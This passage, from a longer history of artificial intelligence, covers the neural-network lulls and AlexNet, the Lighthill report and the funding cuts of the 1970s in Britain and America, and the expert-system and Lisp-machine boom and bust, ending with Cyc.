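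The other reason was that networks with many layers trained badly. The factor h(1 − h) in the formula for u above cannot exceed 0.25, and each further layer contributes another such factor. After ten layers, their product is less than one millionth, so the layers nearest the input receive almost no correction unless large weights make up for it. Sepp Hochreiter analysed this "vanishing gradient" in 1991, and Yoshua Bengio and colleagues did so in 1994.

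This second lull was milder than the first. The cheque readers kept working and a few groups kept improving their networks, but most machine learning researchers preferred other methods.

### The 2012 ImageNet result

ImageNet is a collection of millions of photographs from the web, labelled by paid workers. From 2010 its creators ran an annual contest in which programs had to assign photographs to 1,000 categories. The usual score was the top-five error, the share of photographs for which the right label was not among the program's five best guesses. The winning error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011.

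In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet image-recognition competition. They got an error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up got 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. The 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, but a single network got 18.2%, which would still have won easily.

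*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) describes a network with 60 million parameters and 650,000 units, trained on 1.2 million photographs. The Bell Labs digit network of 1998 had 60,000 parameters and learned from 60,000 small images.

### A new algorithm, more data or cheaper computing

The evidence suggests that the obstacle during the first lull was the lack of a suitable algorithm. Data can't have been the obstacle, since XOR has only four possible examples. The demonstrations of the 1980s needed little computing either. Papert describes a network that learned XOR in 2,232 training steps, and says that the influential demonstrations of the time all ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". He was defending a book that those demonstrations had cast doubt on, but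 his claim about computing is hard to dispute. Cheaper machines may still have helped indirectly. Olazaran notes that in the late 1950s and early 1960s a few centres of symbolic AI, funded by the Pentagon, had most of the access to computers. Researchers elsewhere would have found it easier to experiment once small computers were common.

The algorithm also existed years before it became famous. The Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa had published the underlying calculation in 1970, and Paul Werbos had proposed using it for neural networks in a 1974 Harvard thesis. For at least twelve of the roughly twenty years between the mid-1960s and 1986, the solution existed but hardly anybody in AI had noticed it. Papert attributed the revival to culture, arguing that a public impressed by supercomputers and brain science was ready to like machines that resembled brains. That may explain the newspaper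 coverage, but researchers also had a method that could train multilayer networks, which the perceptron's rule could not.

The second lull ended differently. By 2012, researchers had known about backpropagation for at least the 26 years since the Nature paper, and Kunihiko Fukushima had introduced the layout behind convolutional networks in 1980. The usual explanation, given in a 2025 TechSpot article on the release of AlexNet's code, is that researchers had lacked large datasets and enough computing power.

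The evidence is clearest for computing power. AlexNet trained for five or six days on two graphics cards, chips made for video games that do many calculations in parallel. By a rough calculation, the training took 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. A fast workstation processor of 1998 could do at most about 4 × 10⁸ a second, so the same training would have taken it about forty years. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Lugano, Switzerland, ran something close to a controlled experiment. They returned to the handwritten digits of the 1990s with plain backpropagation and no convolution, but they made the network much bigger, trained it on distorted copies of the old images and ran it on a graphics card. Its error rate of 0.35% was the lowest yet reported on that test.

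The case that data mattered is more indirect. A network with 60 million parameters can memorise a small collection of pictures without learning anything that carries over to new ones. Even with 1.2 million photographs, Krizhevsky and colleagues had to add shifted and mirrored copies to prevent such memorisation. The digit result suggests that big datasets mattered more for hard tasks, such as recognising a thousand kinds of object, than for easy ones.

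Newer techniques also contributed. AlexNet's units passed positive signals on unchanged instead of squeezing them through an S-shaped curve, which removed the shrinking factor described above. In one of the group's tests, this made training about six times faster. The group also switched off half of the units in some layers at random during training, which further reduced memorising. Both techniques refined the existing method. AlexNet combined all three kinds of change, so we can't tell from its result alone how much each contributed.

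Papert warned in 1988 that the new networks solved only toy problems and would scale very badly. His warning seemed roughly right for more than twenty years but was eventually disproved, mainly because computers had become fast enough to test it.

### How the method survived

Machine translation resumed with a new method that used probabilities instead of linguists' rules, but neural network research resumed with the method that had been abandoned. Like the Mark I, AlexNet computed weighted sums and adjusted the weights after mistakes. The method had needed a training rule for hidden layers in 1986, but by 2012 it mostly needed bigger machines and more examples.

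Neural network research could return because a few people had never stopped working on it, usually outside AI. During the 1970s, small groups studied neural networks as models of the brain or of memory, including Teuvo Kohonen's in Finland and Stephen Grossberg's in the United States. Olazaran found that such work survived better in Europe than in America. Widrow's learning rule became a commercial success after he had left the field. Engineers used it to cancel echoes on telephone lines and to adapt modems to each line, and Widrow later described the part that did this in a cheap modem as a neural network with one neuron.

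The 1986 revival also came largely from outside mainstream AI. Rumelhart was a psychologist, and Hinton had trained in psychology as well as AI. Hinton soon left the United States for Toronto, partly in protest at computer scientists' work on missile defence, and Canada became a centre for what his circle called deep learning. Other groups worked in New York, Montreal and Lugano. The research didn't take many people. In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students spent a few months at Microsoft and matched a speech recognition system that the company had been developing for more than a decade.

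By then, many of these researchers no longer thought of themselves as working in AI. Their main conference, founded in 1987, outgrew the one held by the American AI association. In 2011, a year before AlexNet, Michael Wooldridge, the chair of Europe's main AI conference, invited machine learning specialists to join its programme committee, but few were interested.

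## The British and American funding cuts of the 1970s

Symbolic AI, the rule-writing approach that had overtaken neural networks, also ran into funding trouble a few years later. Popular histories describe a first AI winter from 1974 to 1980, which began with a critical report in Britain and spread to the United States. Thomas Haigh disputes this in his Communications of the ACM article *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*. Funding in Britain did stall for about ten years, but the evidence for an American stall is much weaker.

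### Why Britain commissioned the Lighthill report

The largest British group was at Edinburgh, where Donald Michie had begun AI research in 1963. Michie wanted to find design principles for intelligent robots. Two colleagues from Cambridge, the chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins and the psychologist Richard Gregory, joined him to study the mind with computers. *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, an insider's history (Howe, 2007), describes disagreements about the purpose of AI from the start. The researchers also competed for computer equipment (Bushell, 2025, *Brain boxes*). Gregory left in 1970, and the Science Research Council, the public funder of most of the work, heard about the quarrels. Edinburgh was meanwhile pressing the council for a PDP-10, the expensive American computer that most US AI laboratories used.

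In September 1971 the council's chairman, Brian Flowers, wrote to Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids. Lighthill had no background in AI. He spent two months reading and talking to people, charged for 39 days at £12.60 a day, and presented his report as a layman's view.

The council said it wanted an independent opinion, but Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found in Lighthill's papers that it had given him a "preliminary steer". Haigh goes further, saying the council wanted grounds for withdrawing Michie's money. Lighthill may not have needed much steering, though. Agar argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. He once delayed a paper on aerodynamic noise for sixteen months to rewrite it for engine designers. The council's decision to cut funding is therefore poor evidence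 that AI had stalled, so the case for a stall has to rest on Lighthill's arguments.

### Lighthill's division of the field

Lighthill finished the report in July 1972, and the council published it the next year with four replies. *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) sorts AI research into categories A, B and C. Category A is advanced automation, meant to replace people at specific tasks such as reading print or assembling products. Category C is the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. Category B is "building robots", which Lighthill also called a bridge because he thought it worthwhile only if it helped the other two. His "robots" included programs without bodies, such as those that play chess.

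Lighthill thought automation and brain modelling had produced respectable results, though fewer than researchers had hoped. He expected automation to do better if it moved closer to industry, and brain modelling if it moved closer to biology and psychology. He thought robot-building, the supposed bridge between the two, had failed, and that without it there was no reason to treat AI as a single field. According to Agar, Michie had drawn a very similar map of the field in 1964, with a question mark on the bridge.

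### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill's main technical argument concerned programs that solve problems by searching through possible sequences of actions. If there are n options at each step and r steps, the number of sequences is

$$n^r$$

Suppose that a robot has ten possible moves at each step and can check a million plans a second. It can check all ten billion plans of ten steps in under three hours, but checking all the plans of fifteen steps would take about 32 years. A computer a thousand times faster could check the fifteen-step plans in twelve days, but would need about 32 years for plans of eighteen steps. This growth in the number of plans is called the combinatorial explosion, and it is why Lighthill thought that faster computers would not make general-purpose programs work.

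The usual remedy is a heuristic, a rule of thumb for deciding which options to ignore. If a heuristic leaves only three moves at each step, there are about 14 million fifteen-step plans, and the robot can check them in 14 seconds. Lighthill agreed that heuristics worked, but he objected that people had to supply them from detailed knowledge of each subject, so a program good at chemistry would be no help with anything else.

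The best counterexample was Terry Winograd's program at MIT, which could discuss and rearrange coloured blocks on a simulated table. Lighthill admired it, but pointed out that it needed a large computer to hold a slow conversation about a very narrow subject. He expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent its methods from being extended to a much wider range of subjects.

John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the field's founders, objected in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had developed heuristics to deal with it. This is a fair complaint about Lighthill's history, but it doesn't show that heuristics would be enough. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex University, replied more cautiously that nobody could yet know how much heuristics would achieve.

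Lighthill's forecasts have a mixed record. He reported a general view that broad systems able to learn and to handle a large body of knowledge were unrealistic in the twentieth century, and none appeared. Such systems later came from neural networks, a successor method. But he also described handwriting recognition as completely out of reach, which the Bell Labs cheque readers disproved in the 1990s. When he wrote, chess programs played like good club players, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. Deep Blue still used search and heuristics, but much of the improvement came from faster hardware, including specialised chips that let it examine about 200 million positions a second.

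### The replies

Sutherland wanted category B to stand for basic research. He argued that its subject was how any system could behave intelligently, whether or not the answer was useful to industry or true of brains. He credited this work with most of the field's new ideas and programming languages. But he thought much British work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories, and that there were too few good researchers to justify spending £1 million at once. He recommended training young people in the United States and buying a PDP-10.

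Michie compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories. Aerodynamics connects aircraft design with the flight of birds, and Michie argued that AI needed a similar theory of intelligence, with robots as equipment for testing it. He also complained that Lighthill had listed leading Americans among his sources but had read their work without asking for their views.

The other two replies were less helpful to Edinburgh. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with Lighthill and said that many of the programming ideas credited to AI had come from elsewhere, but warned that it would be disastrous to stop supporting everything labelled AI. Longuet-Higgins, Michie's own colleague, wrote that the main scientific value of AI lay in explaining human thought, and proposed the name "cognitive science". McCarthy conceded that many AI papers announced that a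 computer had done something new, without explaining how. The council could find support for a cut among people who knew the field well.

### Edinburgh until the Alvey programme

Money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly, according to Bushell. Edinburgh University's own review recommended in 1974 that it keep AI but reorganise it. The university created a single Department of Artificial Intelligence and put Michie in a separate unit. Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex, the other main British centre, where he worked on computer vision. Gregory was already running a laboratory in Bristol funded by the Medical Research Council. By 1979 the Edinburgh department had only four academic staff, according to *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024).

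Some of the research continued on this smaller scale. Between 1973 and 1976 the team developed Freddy II, a robot that could find the parts of a wooden toy in a heap and assemble them. David Warren and colleagues produced an efficient version of Prolog, a language in which programmers state facts and rules and the computer derives conclusions from them. Longuet-Higgins supervised Geoffrey Hinton's 1977 doctoral thesis.

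In 1982 the research council asked for another review. Needham, who had sided with Lighthill nine years earlier, wrote it with the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer, and they recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. The Alvey programme, Britain's answer to Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, followed in 1983 and paid for joint research by companies and universities in several areas of computing. It was worth about £350 million over five years, roughly £200 million of it from the government. Edinburgh's AI department grew from four academic staff to fifteen.

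Howe attributes the change of mood to expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task such as diagnosing a fault. These were symbolic programs full of detailed human knowledge, the kind Lighthill had said would work. British funding returned after about a decade, for a narrower version of the old method. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish by sidelining Michie. The report may have reduced the quarrelling, but the department was hardly flourishing with four academic staff.

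### The American law of 1969

In the United States, most AI funding came from the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, which became DARPA in 1972. During the 1960s it gave large sums to a few laboratories and set few specific objectives. MIT, for example, spent about a third of a $2.3 million annual computing budget on AI.

Congress made this harder to justify with the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the military from funding research without a direct connection to a specific military function. The amendment was section 203 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1970, which became law in November 1969. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) gives the correct year, while Haigh dates the law to 1973. Congress loosened the wording a year later to allow research with a potential military use, but the agency's managers continued to ask for practical results.

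The date shows that the American tightening began more than three years before Lighthill's report came out. Lighthill's criticism added to the pressure by leading the Defense Department to set up a panel on DARPA's AI research. The panel raised some of the same doubts, and DARPA then moved money out of robotics. This hurt the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which had built a mobile robot called Shakey. But the National Research Council says that the flow of money to MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon did not "cease or even diminish much". These laboratories mainly lost freedom, since they now had to write more reports and show more tangible results.

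### DARPA's speech programme

The clearest American cut was in speech research. Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, began the Speech Understanding Research programme in 1971, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted a system that could follow continuous speech by anyone, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. His advisers reduced the target to 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and planned to continue for another five.

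When the first five years ended in 1976, Carnegie Mellon's Harpy came closest to the target. Dennis Klatt of MIT reported in a 1977 review that Harpy, with a vocabulary of 1,011 words, understood about 95% of its test sentences, against a target of at least 90%. Bolt, Beranek and Newman's system understood 44%, and nobody tested the one that SRI had developed with another company.

DARPA and the researchers had not fully agreed beforehand how to run the tests. Harpy could recognise only sentences that fit its built-in grammar, which made the task much easier than recognising ordinary conversation. The target had permitted an artificial grammar, so there was a good case that Harpy had met it. Some DARPA managers still thought the programme had failed, and the agency did not fund the second five years.

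DARPA resumed large-scale speech research in 1984 after an eight-year funding stall, this time with tests agreed in advance. In the meantime, IBM and other companies had kept working on the problem and made slow but steady progress. The successor method had begun inside the cancelled programme at Carnegie Mellon, where James Baker wrote a system called Dragon that relied on probabilities, much as IBM's did. James and Janet Baker moved to IBM in 1975, and in 1997 their own company released a dictation program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

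### What DARPA spent

The National Research Council gives DARPA's yearly AI spending only from 1984 to 1988, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Basic research | Applied research | DARPA total | All federal AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 21.6 | 56 | 77.6 | 105.6 |
| 1985 | 34.1 | 78 | 112.1 | 157.1 |
| 1986 | 41 | 138 | 179 | 252 |
| 1987 | 44 | 135.5 | 179.5 | 257 |
| 1988 | 36 | 151 | 187 | 274 |

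These figures show that AI funding was growing fast by the mid-1980s and that most of DARPA's share went to applied work. This fits the account that laboratories lost freedom more than money, but the figures can't show whether spending fell in the 1970s.

### Whether the 1970s were a winter

Haigh's case against a general winter rests on the number of people interested in AI. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society for computer scientists, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Its growth sped up from roughly 19% a year before the Lighthill report to 23% a year after it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so the AI group wasn't just growing along with computing. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and researchers founded a separate American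 AI association in 1979. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the decade.

Membership is good evidence of interest, but joining a society costs little, and a member might be a student or a programmer with no research grant, so the count could have tripled while research money fell. Mentions in books are even weaker evidence, since some of those books attack AI.

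The opposing view comes largely from people at the elite laboratories. Haigh accepts that any slowdown at DARPA would have affected those laboratories most, and notes that their researchers were also the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. Their recollections are good evidence of how work changed at a few places, but weak evidence about the rest of the field. Even at the elite laboratories, the loss of money seems to have been limited. The National Research Council interviewed several leaders of AI research centres, who had good reason to remember cuts, and still concluded that funding for the three biggest university laboratories had held up.

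On this evidence, the United States had no AI winter in the 1970s. Interest rose, and the known cuts fell on particular projects, chiefly robotics at SRI and speech research. Britain came closer to one, although the ACM's figures don't separate British researchers from the rest.

The cuts may also have done harm that appeared only a decade later, as James Hendler, a computer scientist who had worked at DARPA, suggested in a 2008 editorial, *Avoiding Another AI Winter*. Basic research takes years to become useful, so less of it in the 1970s would have left companies short of new ideas when they were trying to build products in the 1980s. The timing fits, and Haigh's membership figures don't contradict it, because a field can gain members while fewer of them do basic research. But the 1970s also produced Prolog and much of the work behind expert systems, and the collapse of the late 1980s had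 more immediate causes, including cheap workstations that undercut specialised AI computers. If Hendler is right, though, progress could slow several years after a funding cut, even if the money has returned by then.

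## Expert systems and Lisp machines

The expert systems that helped restore British funding in 1983 also gave AI its first commercial boom. Companies spent heavily on these programs in the mid-1980s, but within a few years most of the firms selling them had shrunk, merged or gone bankrupt.

### How an expert system works

An expert system contains facts about a case and a set of if-then rules. A separate program, the inference engine, determines which rules apply. One early system, Stanford's MYCIN, advised doctors on antibiotics. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) gives one of its rules: if a patient has meningitis that may be bacterial, the stained sample shows no organisms, and the patient has serious burns, then there is some evidence of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The engine contained no medical knowledge, so the Stanford team could remove MYCIN's rules and reuse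 the rest, called a shell, for other subjects.

Suppose a gardener writes three rules about sick houseplants:

1. If the leaves are yellow and the soil is wet, the plant is overwatered.
2. If the plant is overwatered and the pot has no drainage holes, the roots are rotting.
3. If the roots are rotting, replace the wet soil with dry soil.

Forward chaining starts from the facts. The owner enters "yellow leaves", "wet soil" and "no drainage holes". At first these facts meet all the conditions of rule 1 only, so the engine adds "overwatered" to the facts. Rule 2 now applies, and the engine adds "roots rotting". That triggers rule 3, and the program recommends dry soil. The engine stops when no rule can add a new fact.

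Backward chaining starts from a possible conclusion and looks for rules and facts that support it. To decide whether the owner should replace the soil, the engine finds rule 3, which requires rotting roots. Rule 2 can establish rotting roots if the plant is overwatered, and rule 1 can establish overwatering if the leaves are yellow. No rule can establish whether the leaves are yellow, so the program asks the owner. If the answer is no, it drops this conclusion without asking about the soil or the pot.

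MYCIN chained backwards, which suits diagnosis because there are few possible conclusions and every question or test takes time. Forward chaining suits tasks such as assembling a computer from parts, where there are too many possible results to check one by one. Under either method, the program can list the rules that led to its answer. Phillips notes that users distrusted systems that gave no explanation.

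### XCON at Digital Equipment

XCON, also known as R1, persuaded many companies that expert systems were useful. It was used at the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which let customers choose from hundreds of components for its VAX computers. Orders often left out a necessary part, and staff checked them by hand because DEC had failed to automate the job with ordinary programs. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who later spoke on the 1984 "AI winter" panel, began working on the problem in December 1978.

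McDermott spent a few days learning the basics at DEC, studied two manuals, and wrote a prototype with about 250 rules. He then showed its output to DEC's specialists, asked them what was wrong, and corrected or added rules. After five months the program had about 750 rules. According to McDermott's *The Formative Years*, it needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task, which came as a surprise.

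XCON chained forwards, adding one piece of the design at a time. McDermott (1980) reports in *R1* that a typical order had 90 components and took about 1,000 steps and two and a half minutes of computing. About three rules could follow any given rule. By the formula Lighthill had used against AI, that makes 3¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, a number with 478 digits. XCON hardly searched them because its rules were specific enough to pick out an acceptable next step. When two rules applied and one was a special case of the other, XCON chose the more specific rule.

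In late 1979 six specialists checked XCON's designs for 50 real orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. DEC began using the program regularly in January 1980. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98% accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, which puts the savings at $25 million a year. DEC said that XCON and a related system together saved more than $40 million a year.

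The first release had 772 rules, according to McDermott's 1980 paper. Histories often give only the 480 that were about configuring computers and leave out the 292 that did more general work. Polit, in *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside DEC, says the total had reached about 1,000 by the time DEC's own staff could maintain the program, and 2,500 by about 1984. Soloway (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, gives 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, or roughly 60 a week.

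DEC had expected to run the program much as it came from the university, but had to train people to maintain it. It eventually set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM.

XCON still saved DEC far more than it cost to maintain. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who led the early work on expert systems, put its maintenance cost at $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars, about 11% of even the lower savings estimate. But DEC was a very large company with a very expensive bottleneck, and a firm that could save only $2 million a year would have lost money on the same upkeep.

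### Why the rules were hard to write and harder to maintain

The first difficulty was getting knowledge out of experts, who often can't explain how they reach a decision until they see a program get it wrong. The Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018) is the transcript of a meeting where pioneers of the business discussed its decline. Feigenbaum recalled that in 1987 he asked the president of Fujitsu Laboratories, an AI enthusiast, what message to take home from Japan. The president replied, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge."

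Feigenbaum has maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules can match a good professional. XCON's first year partly supports this, since fewer than 800 rules handled most orders. But DEC kept changing its products, so rules that were sufficient in 1980 were soon out of date.

Expert systems were also brittle, meaning they failed badly on cases their developers had not foreseen. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, noted that the rules often did not specify the limits of the knowledge in them. The gardener's three rules have this problem. Golden sweet flag is a marsh plant with yellow leaves that thrives in wet soil. If somebody grows one in a pot without drainage holes, the program will diagnose rotting roots and recommend dry soil, which could kill a healthy plant. A human gardener would recognise the plant, or at least admit not knowing it.

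The gardener can repair rule 1 by adding "and it is not a marsh plant". Every such repair makes the rules longer or more numerous, and the rules affect one another. Suppose the gardener also adds a fourth rule, "If the soil is dry, water the plant until the soil is wet." With the original sick plant, rule 3 replaces the wet soil with dry soil, and rule 4 waters it until it is wet again. Rules 1, 2 and 3 then apply again in turn, so the program never stops, even though each rule looks reasonable on its own.

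XCON apparently had the same trouble. In a comment on Software Memories' *AI memories*, a reader who had helped bring the program into everyday use at DEC recalls that new rules regularly sent it into loops, which took hours to find and remove. The programmers eventually added a counter that forced the rules to run in a set order. This is one person's recollection, decades later, but Soloway also found in 1987 that XCON was becoming harder to change. By then, DEC was rewriting it in a new language designed to make maintenance easier.

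Upkeep can grow faster than the number of rules because rules can interact. As a rough measure, n rules form n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might interact. XCON had 772 rules in 1980, which formed about 298,000 pairs, and 6,200 rules in 1987, which formed about 19 million. The number of pairs grew about 65-fold while the number of rules grew eightfold. Most pairs never interact, but whoever adds a rule has to find out which ones do.

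### The market for shells

Senator gives about $1 billion as a typical estimate of commercial investment in expert systems in 1985. Phillips puts sales that year at $74 million. Part of the gap is presumably what IBM, General Motors and other large companies spent building their own systems. The American, British and Japanese governments added to the excitement by funding AI.

The best-known software firms were Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group. They mainly sold shells, and IntelliCorp's cost $60,000. Supplying the rules was the expensive part, and it was left to the buyers, few of whom had staff who could do it. Doug Lenat, who advised Inference, told the museum's meeting that customers usually began by switching off the product's advanced features because they didn't understand them. Denny Brown said Teknowledge's successful projects had needed people with master's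 degrees in AI from Stanford.

The firms therefore did much of the work themselves, as consultants. Their investors disliked this, because a consultancy can grow only by hiring more people, while another copy of a program costs almost nothing. Corporate computer departments were also an obstacle, because they ran the company's databases in ordinary programming languages and did not want software that needed Lisp, the language most AI researchers used. When Feigenbaum tried to get IntelliCorp's product from Shell's research group into its main computer department, the manager there thought the idea was crazy.

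Early sales had hidden these problems. Brad Allen of Inference recalled that the company was taking in a million dollars a month almost as soon as it shipped its product. Most buyers were research groups and government contractors who wanted to try the technology. After trying it, they decided it was too expensive or that they could build their own.

Some expert systems did very well. American Express used one from Inference to help decide whether to approve unusual card purchases, and Phillips reports an annual return of 45% to 67% on the investment. Teknowledge helped build a system that looked for fraud and mismanagement at car dealerships. Shortly before it was ready, one dealership's bankruptcy cost the client $8 million. The developers ran the unfinished program on the dealership's old accounts and found that it would have flagged the problem about a year before the bankruptcy.

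These successes were too few to meet the forecasts. In 1986 analysts predicted that the AI market would be worth between $2 billion and $12 billion by 1990. Phillips puts actual revenue at about $400 million but warns that all such figures are rough.

### Lisp machines and the workstations that replaced them

Many early expert systems ran on Lisp machines, computers designed for the Lisp language. In Lisp, each piece of data carries a tag that identifies its type, such as a number or a list. The tags let programmers write flexible programs quickly, but an ordinary processor needs extra instructions to check them. Lisp programs also needed more memory than most computers of the 1970s could handle.

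Richard Greenblatt, Tom Knight and colleagues at MIT's AI laboratory had a prototype of a faster machine by 1974. In 1980 people from the laboratory founded two rival companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., to sell such machines. The machines had windows, a mouse and excellent programming tools years before most computers did. Lisp Machines Inc. sold about a dozen in its first year, at $100,000 each. By 1986 the market was worth $200 million. Symbolics held 58% of it, and Lisp Machines Inc., Texas Instruments and Xerox held most of the rest.

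Meanwhile, companies such as Sun Microsystems were selling general-purpose workstations to many more customers, so they could spend more on improving their machines. Suppose a special chip runs Lisp ten times as fast as an ordinary one, and ordinary chips double in speed every eighteen months. The ordinary chips will catch up in about five years unless the special chip improves too, and a small company has to pay for that improvement from far fewer sales.

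Knight told Phillips that Symbolics machines remained much more productive to work on than Sun's but cost about twice as much. Symbolics cut its price from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years and still lost customers. It also made avoidable mistakes, such as signing ten-year leases on offices it turned out not to need. Knight thought even good management might not have saved the company. By 1999 an ordinary DEC computer could imitate a Symbolics machine in software and run its programs about as fast as the original.

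The fall of the Lisp machine is weak evidence that AI had stopped progressing. Customers could run the same kind of program on a cheaper computer, so the industry could collapse without any loss of capability.

### What became of the firms

| Firm | Founded | Main product | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 1979 | Shell | Moved into call-centre software, went public in 1995, found a buyer in 1999 |
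| IntelliCorp | 1980 | Shell | Moved into business software, sold its assets in 2019 |
| Teknowledge | 1981 | Shells | Lost $10 million in 1988, merged with a manufacturing-software firm, closed between 2007 and 2010 |
| Carnegie Group | 1983 | Shell and custom systems | Logica bought it for $35 million in 1998 |
| Lisp Machines Inc. | 1980 | Lisp machines | Filed for bankruptcy in 1987 |
| Symbolics | 1980 | Lisp machines | Filed for bankruptcy in 1993 |

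Texas Instruments and Xerox survived but gave up making Lisp machines. The software firms that lasted longest stopped selling shells and focused on a particular business problem. Inference, for example, did well with a program that helped call-centre staff answer customers.

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas that many people doubted, led to impressive prototypes, and were sold by start-ups with close ties to universities. Database companies such as Oracle became enormously successful, but Haigh argues that expert systems failed commercially because most companies couldn't develop the skills to use them. Companies that had bought the software to replace scarce experts found that they had to hire specialists who were also scarce.

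The pioneers at the museum's meeting disagreed about why the companies failed. Peter Friedland, a co-founder of IntelliCorp, blamed management and thought an exceptional chief executive could have kept any of them alive. Paul Harmon, who had written a newsletter about the industry, thought there had never been enough demand. Brown pointed out that databases had a common language, SQL, while every shell was different. Brian McCune, who had built expert systems for the military, replied that standards develop after a technology has succeeded.

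Harmon's explanation fits the evidence best. Companies selling expert-system shells, including those with cheap programs for personal computers, faded at about the same time despite having very different managers, products and prices. Database firms with academic founders and ordinary executives prospered because almost every large organisation already kept records and wanted a better way to keep them. But few organisations had several narrow, valuable and stable problems that an expert could reduce to rules.

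### Dating the winter

Accounts usually date the second AI winter from 1987 to 1993. Those years match the bankruptcies of the two Lisp machine makers, so they are reasonable dates for the commercial collapse. Other measures give a longer slump:

| Measure | Peak | Low point | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance at AI conferences | 1986 | About 1999 | Early 2010s |
| Mentions of "artificial intelligence" in print | 1980s | Still falling in 2010 | After 2010 |
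| Turing Awards for AI, computing's top prize | 1994 (last award) | None from 1995 to 2010 | 2011 |

The attendance figures come from Haigh's *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. They are the best of these measures because going to a conference costs money, but they don't cover the same field throughout. In 1986 most attendees went to one of two general conferences, where expert systems were prominent. By the early 2010s attendance was spread across about a dozen conferences on subjects such as robots, neural networks and computer vision.

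Printed mentions show how much people talked about AI, not how much research they did. At the peak of the boom, "expert systems" appeared in print as often as "artificial intelligence". Both phrases then became much rarer, and by 2010 "artificial intelligence" appeared less than a third as often as it had at its peak.

Turing Awards are the weakest guide, because they usually come long after the work. Judea Pearl won the 2011 award for research he had set out in a 1988 book. Many expert systems either ignored uncertainty or used confidence scores that their developers had more or less made up. Pearl's Bayesian networks addressed this weakness by combining uncertain evidence according to the laws of probability. One of the methods that replaced hand-written rules was therefore available in the first years of the winter.

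Government research funding fell later than sales. According to the National Research Council, American federal spending on AI research was still rising in 1988, a year after Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt. The slump also varied by country. Haigh notes that AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### Rules without the name

Expert systems never came back as an industry. Harmon said in 2018 that the expected demand had never appeared in thirty years. But Feigenbaum told the same meeting that rule-based systems were thriving inside ordinary software, and Senator describes how Oracle and other database companies built rule processing into their products. Feigenbaum recalled that some Oracle employees had attended one of his tutorials in the mid-1980s and decided by the afternoon coffee break that they could add the technique themselves.

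During the 1990s, several companies that sold expert-system shells began marketing their engines as tools for "business rules", such as a bank's conditions for approving a loan. Harmon said that Wells Fargo had a team of about 300 people working on business rules. These rules avoid the worst problem of expert systems, the need to interview experts, because the company has already written down its procedures. They also do less, since they apply a policy rather than try to reproduce a specialist's judgement.

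The rules in expert systems remained useful for the work they could already do in 1985, but writing more of them did not lead to systems with much broader abilities.

### Cyc

Lenat thought that expert systems were brittle because they lacked common sense, such as the knowledge that people can't be in two places at once. He spent decades trying to fix this with Cyc, a project that began in the early 1980s at a research consortium of American companies in Austin, Texas. He planned to write down enough everyday knowledge, by hand and in formal logic, that the program could learn the rest by reading. He estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years.

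The first estimate for finishing Cyc was ten years. In 1989 the team expected to need another five, and in 1999 a former project leader told Phillips that a consumer product was still about ten years away. The consortium dropped Cyc at the end of 1994, and Lenat continued it through a company, Cycorp. Cyc has grown to about 30 million rules.

Cyc never reached the point of learning mainly by reading. One reason, according to Haigh, is that the team found it impossible to keep so much knowledge consistent. For example, "Vampires don't exist" and "Vampires drink blood" are both reasonable entries, but the program also needs a record that the second is true only in stories. Cyc's developers handled this by dividing the knowledge into separate contexts, which meant more work for the people writing it. Language models later acquired much of the same everyday knowledge from text, without anybody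 writing it out as rules.

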